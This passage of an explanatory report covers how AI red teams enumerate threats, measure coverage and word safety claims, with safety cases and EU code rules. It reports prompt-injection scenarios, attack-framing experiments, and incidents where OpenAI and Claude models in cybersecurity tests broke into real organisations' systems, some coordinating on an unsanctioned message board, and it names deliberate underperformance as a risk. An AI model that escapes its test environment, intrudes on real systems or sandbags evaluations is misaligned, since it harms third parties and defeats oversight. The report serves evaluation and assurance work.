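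Neither Ritchey nor Johansen reported a comparison between two groups, but the wargame partly provides one. The teams agreed on what could go wrong in general but much less on how an attacker would cause it. Their different roles and information may partly explain this, and one wargame can't show how other teams would compare. Some questions still needed practical tests, such as whether patterned patches could hide a person from the drones' cameras.

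Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from a general taxonomy. They consider a complete list of the ways AI could cause harm impossible, so they sample the hazards systematically. Their taxonomy has four main categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | what the system can do | planning a series of actions |
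| Domain knowledge | what it knows that could enable harm | how to write a convincing scam |
| Affordances | how it connects to its surroundings, including unintended access points | the company's email |
| Impact domains | where the harm occurs | an employee's privacy |

The top three of the taxonomy's five levels aim for broad coverage. The bottom two list clusters of hazards and individual hazards as examples, which assessors have to supplement for their own system. This fits the wargame, where the two teams agreed more about losses and hazards than about attacks.

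Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a bottleneck analysis to find hazards that the examples omit. The assessor imagines one aspect of the system at its highest plausible level, keeps the others fixed, and asks what new harm becomes possible. The office assistant's team could ask what would happen if the assistant had every tool the company might connect to it. If one of these tools made payments, "unauthorised action" would include both moving a meeting and emptying an account, so the team would have a good reason to split that value.

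Changing one aspect at a time can miss harms that need two changes, just as Wan and Wang's single-change tests missed failures under joint changes. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore add an interaction analysis, in which a team considers how a risk from one aspect might amplify a risk from another. For 20 aspects, a team would need 20 bottleneck analyses but 190 comparisons to check every pair. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they accept less detail on each risk to cover a broader range.

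Different methods of listing threats are likely to miss different things. A system diagram can leave out a connection, an analysis of losses can omit a harm that the system's owner doesn't recognise as a loss, and a general taxonomy can be too abstract to suggest a particular attack. A team with enough time could therefore build two lists separately, using different methods, and investigate every threat that appears on only one.

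### How complete are such lists?

In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark*, Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026) took a published threat model of a browser isolation system, which separates web browsing from the rest of a user's computer, and hid its 11 threats and 6 risks from a language model. They gave the language model only the description of the system, including its components, users, data flows, trust boundaries and assumptions. The language model produced 12 threats and 12 risks, which they compared with the hidden ones.

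| | On the hidden list | Fully matched | Partly matched | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 11 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Risks | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

In the same comparison, threat coverage is 45% if only full matches count, 73% if partial matches get half credit, and 100% if any match is enough. Grynets and colleagues say the main weakness was "framing rather than recall". For example, the hidden list included a takeover of the part of the system that manages everything else. The model split this into several smaller risks, such as someone gaining extra privileges or altering the audit logs. Each of these might be easier to test, but a reviewer had to decide whether together they amounted to the original threat.

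The result is encouraging for a first draft, but it covers only one system, and the matching was manual. The threat model came from a public library, so the language model might also have seen it in training. A more fundamental limitation is that matching the hidden list can't reveal a threat that both lists omit. If the lists were independent, their complete overlap would suggest that few threats were missing from both. But a language model learns about security from the same kind of writing that experts read, so both lists may well omit the same threats.

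In a second experiment, Grynets and colleagues tested whether a list made for a particular system is more useful than a general one. A coding agent wrote the software behind a tennis court booking service three times under each of three conditions. The researchers then ran 221 tests that the agent hadn't seen.

| What the agent received about security | Typical number of failed tests | Failures in business logic |
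|---|---|---|
| No explicit requirements | 50 | 17 |
| A general web security standard | 42 | 15 |
| A security model of this service | 36 | 9 |

"Business logic" means the service's own rules, such as which courts a manager may change. The general standard helped little here because it can't include rules specific to one business. The experiment measured how well lists guide programmers, not red teams, and some of the failures were only formatting errors. But the results support deriving at least part of a threat list from the system itself, and the 36 remaining failures show that testing is still needed afterwards.

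### Does a list narrow the search?

A list can help testers remember threats, but its wording also influences what they try. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and identifies 13 dimensions along which their instructions varied. Some instructions were only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories.

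To measure the effect, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five organisations and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, these levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life with an emphasis on making a particular poison. The result was 45 sets of instructions. One attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each set and tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total. These are the success rates:

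| Harm | Broad | Narrower | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| To autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

The differences were larger for some models. Against GLM-5.2, attacks under the broad label "physical harm" worked 13.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% for attacks aimed at the specific harm. Feffer and colleagues think naming a severe harm triggers refusals that vaguer requests avoid. The automated judge also grouped successes of different severity together, so some of the broad attacks may have succeeded by asking for something milder.

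Broad values in a table can make results misleading. A team that tests "physical harm" measures whatever its attackers happen to ask for under that label, so the result could overstate the risk from one specific harm and understate the risk from another. For psychological harm, the specific instructions had the highest success rate, so a team that tested only the broad label would have underestimated that risk.

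Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". A red team may find few harms of some kind because of its instructions as well as the model.

Instructions that defined the harm succeeded less often than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%), which is awkward for anyone building a table. Instructions with examples did better than those without (21.7% against 14.4%). But the definitions and examples came with the five original texts, so other differences between those texts may explain these results. The main patterns also appeared when the attacker or the target was a stronger, proprietary model.

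The attackers were all language models, and human testers might react differently. The study also measured how often attacks worked, not how many kinds of threat they revealed. It is therefore good evidence that wording affects results, but weaker evidence that structure makes testers overlook threats.

Weidinger and colleagues' project gives more direct evidence of narrowing, since its instructions drew testers away from advice and recommendations, a common topic in the flagged real conversations. But Wei and colleagues' automated search found problems in fewer categories without its coverage requirement. Structure seems to make testing cover more of the items on a list and less of everything else.

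A red team can get some of both benefits by reserving part of its time for people who haven't seen the table. It can then try to sort their attacks into the table's configurations. Any attack that doesn't fit points to a missing value or parameter. None of these studies tested how to divide the time, so a team would have to adjust the split based on how often the unstructured attacks reveal something new.

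### When the test itself is the route

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in its internal cybersecurity tests had reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) visited OpenAI's offices to examine the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

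According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, its existing controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound network activity and contact with prohibited destinations, so the company had considered at least the general threat of an attack through the test environment. The report attributes the incident to a combination of unexpected coordination between test runs, previously unknown software vulnerabilities and indirect network paths. It warns that people may miss such combinations when they assess each weakness separately.

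A table like the office assistant's might have included the route but not the value "many agents working together". But better lists alone might not have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, so a small random sample would probably have missed all six.

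Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that provided the test environment. This resembles a mistaken constraint more than a forgotten threat, because people had assumed that "test environment" and "real target" could not occur together. Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet before the tests would have helped, and this check would have tested the constraint. It also says it needs to change how it models such threats, because a capable agent can be dangerous even in an environment that contains only fictional targets.

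Both companies wrote their accounts after the incidents, and neither shows whether a threat model published before July had named the test environment as a route. Some published lists were at least broad enough to include it. Wisakanto and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy covers unintended access points, and Shostack, discussing over-reliance, warns about models with network access. But a broad heading doesn't ensure that anyone will test each threat it could include, and a developer using either list would still have had to think of its own test environment.

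The office assistant's table couldn't describe these incidents even if its team added the test environment. All three attackers on its list are people, and all three aims are harmful. In these incidents, Claude was trying to complete the task it had been given, and Anthropic saw no evidence that it was pursuing a goal of its own. The team could add "the assistant itself" as an attacker and "complete the assigned task" as an aim, which would raise the number of pairs from 89 to 114. But the new attacker wouldn't fit any of the four entry points, because nobody has to send the assistant anything to start such an attack.

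A separate table for what the assistant might do unprompted would probably be clearer. That table should also cover the red team's own tests, since an assistant connected to a real mailbox during an exercise could send real data to an outsider.

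## How should a coverage claim be worded and checked?

A company usually reports its red team's coverage to support a decision, such as whether to release a product. It can set out the full reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries already use safety cases.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. An argument can break a broad claim into narrower ones, or replace an untestable claim with a similar testable one. The first step needs a further claim that the narrower claims together cover the broad one, and the second needs a further claim that the replacement is close enough to the original. The template also lists "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence.

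Teams use enumeration to break up a broad claim. Suppose the office assistant's owner claims that attacks on the assistant pose no unacceptable risk. The team would list the scenarios that matter and give evidence on each. If the list left out a serious scenario, the main claim could be false even if all the evidence were sound.

### Who attacks, how, and what

The template is for arguing that an AI model isn't capable enough to create unacceptable cyber risk, even with no safeguards. Each step has its own reason for thinking that nothing is missing:

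| Step | How the developer divides the claim | Why the parts should be complete |
|---|---|---|
| All risks | cyber, weapons, loss of control and so on | assessments by governments and other third parties |
| Cyber risk | conventional attacks, novel attacks | logic, since every attack is one or the other |
| Conventional attacks | combinations of threat actor, harm vector and target | risk modelling by recognised experts, or outside review |
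| Suitability of the test tasks | choice of tasks, pass mark | an assumption |
| Reasons a test might understate ability | too little effort by testers, deliberate underperformance by the model | an assumption |

The third row depends on whether a table like the office assistant's is complete. One combination in the table is a person without technical skills (the actor) who uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities (the harm vector) in critical national infrastructure (the target). The developer has to justify its choice of combinations. Goemans and colleagues name a defeater: governments keep some attack methods secret, so a list drawn from public sources will omit them. Working with national cybersecurity agencies may help.

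Checklists can also help, though Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) say in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that even their own long catalogue isn't exhaustive.

The split between conventional and novel attacks covers every attack only because "novel" includes everything that isn't conventional, and such a catch-all category is hard to test. The template therefore relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the system offline. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur faster than monitoring can detect it and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

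Under the template, developers don't have to test every combination, but they should evaluate at least the "easiest" ones, those that need the least sophisticated abilities, because a system that can't help with them is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This greatly shortens the work, but it assumes that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the model. That assumption is worth checking because Wan and Wang's vision models sometimes handled a badly damaged question and then failed a lightly damaged one.

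*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a simpler argument of the same kind, with a list of dangerous capabilities and evidence that the system lacks each one. This argument also works only if the list is right. A developer whose model has the capabilities can't use either argument and would have to argue from its safeguards instead.

### Joining scenarios to numbers

Writing a safety case is a poor way to find missing scenarios. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that safety-case writers look for the minimum evidence that would support a claim of safety, whereas people who build scenarios try to trace the routes to harm. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that a convincing safety case can hide plausible failures that nobody examined. She recommends that the writers try to show that the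 system is unsafe.

Touzet and colleagues want developers to build the scenarios first, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and then use the results as evidence in the safety case. Without scenarios, developers tend to estimate whatever is easy to measure, such as a model's score on a benchmark. They also need the estimates to decide which threat to deal with first.

The estimates also have to account for how the steps of a scenario depend on each other. Suppose one scam email in ten gets past the spam filter of the office assistant's company, and the assistant obeys 1% of the emails in the red team's tests. Multiplying the two gives a success rate of 0.1%. But the emails that get past the filter may also be the most convincing ones. If the assistant obeys 5% of those, the true rate is 0.5%. Touzet and colleagues recommend methods that allow for such dependence, such as Bayesian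 networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others. The red team could also test with emails that have already passed the filter.

Dependence between claims matters for the safety case itself. If an argument needs ten claims to be true and its writers are 95% sure of each, their confidence in the conclusion is about 60% if the claims are independent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

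### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), gives the code's publication date as 10 July 2025 and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. In September 2026 the page mentioned no later version.

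The part on risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies only to developers of the most advanced models, so it wouldn't bind the office assistant's owner. Signatories must compile a list of possible risks from five broad types, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and work out which of them are "systemic", roughly meaning large in scale and specific to highly capable models. They must also include four risks that the code names:

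- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

For each identified risk, signatories must then develop "appropriate" scenarios, and their number and level of detail must also be "appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose. The code sets no minimum number of scenarios, no parameters to combine and no measure of coverage.

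This gap can affect how much outside scrutiny a model gets. Signatories normally need independent evaluators, but not for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. One condition is that the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario. A developer that has imagined fewer scenarios will find this condition easier to meet, although the model's benchmark scores and known differences also count.

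The reporting rules come closer to what a good coverage claim needs. Signatories report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these developers. In the report, they explain how they scored their tests, why they consider the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Updates carry a version number, a date and a list of changes. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which a fixed list of scenarios could miss.

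Reports that follow all these rules can still be hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes this problem for biological risk, where developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. A shared table of scenarios would give regulators at least one common basis for comparison.

### Two claims from the same 12 tests

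Suppose the office assistant's team has run its repaired array and no attack has succeeded. It could report the result like this:

> Between 7 and 18 September 2026, the red team tested release 4.2 of the office assistant against version 3 of its threat table (five parameters, 216 configurations). Three rules excluded 51 configurations: no outsiders in the chat, no email attacks with many turns, and no insider attacks through shared documents in a language with little training data. The 12 tests have strength t = 2, meaning they include all 87 possible pairs of values. They also include 117 of the 243 possible triples and 12 of the 165 remaining configurations. The team ran each test 299 times, with a different text prompt each time. An attack counted as successful if the assistant revealed a planted password, took an action outside its written permissions, or gave an answer that either of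 two reviewers judged to break the company's content rules. None of the 3,588 attacks succeeded. The table does not include images, audio or accidents.

The number of runs lets a reader calculate how high the success rate could still be when no run succeeded. If the prompts are independent, 299 runs with no successes rule out a success rate above 1% for a single test, with 95% confidence. If the 95% confidence has to cover all 12 tests together, the limit for each test rises to about 1.8%, because the team has to divide the 5% chance of error among them (1 − (0.05/12)^(1/299) ≈ 0.018).

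A marketing department could turn the same results into this:

> Our red team covered 100% of the threat model. The office assistant resisted every attack and is safe to use.

| Words | Unsupported inference | What the tests show |
|---|---|---|
| "100%" | The team tried everything in the table. | It tried every possible pair, but only 7% of the possible configurations. |
| "of the threat model" | The table contains every threat that matters. | The table omits images and audio, and the figure depends on three exclusion rules. |
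| "covered" | The tests resemble the attacks that the assistant will meet. | The team chose the tests by rule, without data on how common each attack is. |
| "resisted every attack" | No attack of these 12 kinds works. | An attack that works one time in a thousand would have a 74% chance of getting through 299 runs unnoticed. |
| "is safe to use" | The result holds for later releases and for attackers who adapt. | It holds for release 4.2 and the prompts that the team wrote. |

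The misleading version contains no false number, since 87 of 87 is 100%. Its main fault is that it leaves out the denominator.

### How an outsider can check

A short program can recount the combinations from the table, the three rules and the list of 12 tests, but it can't show that the prompts match their labels. For example, an email labelled "little training data" might be in French. The EU code requires developers to hand over at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If 5% of the office assistant's prompts were mislabelled, all five samples would be correctly labelled 77% of the time. A checker would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

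An outside checker can ask for the reason behind each exclusion rule, look for exceptions, and recalculate coverage. If email attacks could have many turns after all, pair coverage would fall only to 87 of 88, or 99%, but 27 more configurations would be possible, and the team would have tested none of them. The checker should therefore ask how many configurations each rule removes, as well as how many pairs.

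Adding a parameter may not require any new tests if the team has kept its prompts. Suppose an outsider asks whether it matters if an attacker claims to be a manager. That parameter has two values and adds 30 pairs. The outsider can sort the 3,588 logged prompts by whether they include such a claim, and may find that they already cover all 30 pairs. If no prompt included the claim, the tests would cover 102 of 117 pairs, or 87%.

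Four of the 12 tests aim at harmful content, and the verdicts on their 1,196 conversations depend on the reviewers' opinions. New reviewers could judge a sample again without seeing the original verdicts. The checker could mix in some answers that clearly break the rules, to see whether the new reviewers notice them.

**Holding back known failures.** The outside checker collects attacks that worked on an earlier release, doesn't show them to the team, and runs the team's tests on that release. Suppose the release obeyed any instruction that an outsider put in a shared document, and also let outsiders steal data by email. The array includes a test of an outsider using a shared document, so it would probably reveal the first weakness. It would miss the second, which depends on a triple that the array leaves out. Even if the tests found all ten of ten known weaknesses, the checker could be 95%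 confident only that they find at least 74% of similar ones. Undiscovered weaknesses may also be harder to detect than known ones.

All of these checks need more access than the public has under the EU code, which gives it at most a summary of the developer's report. The detailed checking therefore falls to the AI Office, hired evaluators and the company itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists risk assurance among the four responsibilities that a developer must assign. The people responsible for assurance tell the board or a similar body whether the company's risk management is adequate, and they could start by counting the red team's combinations again.

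The AI Office can also demand documents. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office's enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests later that month, some of them about independent evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the office may evaluate a model itself.

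### Do exact figures mislead?

Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical limit on risk because they think linking test results to one would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour" that nobody can reach at present. Touzet and colleagues, who favour numbers, also warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. People are especially likely to do this with a coverage figure because it is exact. A manager who reads "87 of 87" may feel as sure of the assistant's safety as of the count. If the manager then makes 100% a target, the team has a reason to exclude difficult pairs.

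But a vague claim has the disadvantage that nobody can show it to be wrong. If the owner says only that "extensive red-teaming found no serious problems", an outsider has no count to check and no exclusion to dispute. A reader of the longer claim can see that the team tested no images and can ask why. Goemans and colleagues argue similarly that explicit reasoning in safety cases lets people see exactly where they disagree.

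This reply works better for counts than for estimates of risk, since the chance that the assistant will leak data next year depends partly on guesses about attackers. Touzet and colleagues would still quantify such a risk and report the uncertainty, for example with a set of curves showing how far the experts disagree. The EU code also allows a rough category such as "moderate", which may be more honest when the experts have little evidence.

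The owner can reduce the danger of a coverage claim by giving counts instead of a bare percentage and including the least flattering count in the same sentence, as in "all 87 possible pairs, but only 12 of 165 possible configurations". An experiment could test whether managers draw better conclusions from that wording.

Precision can also help attackers. A scammer who reads the full list of tests will see that none covers an outsider stealing data by email. The owner could give the list to an auditor and publish only the counts, the exclusion rules that are safe to reveal and the result. Readers would then have to trust the auditor for the rest, so the owner should include the auditor's name and the checks they carried out in the published claim.
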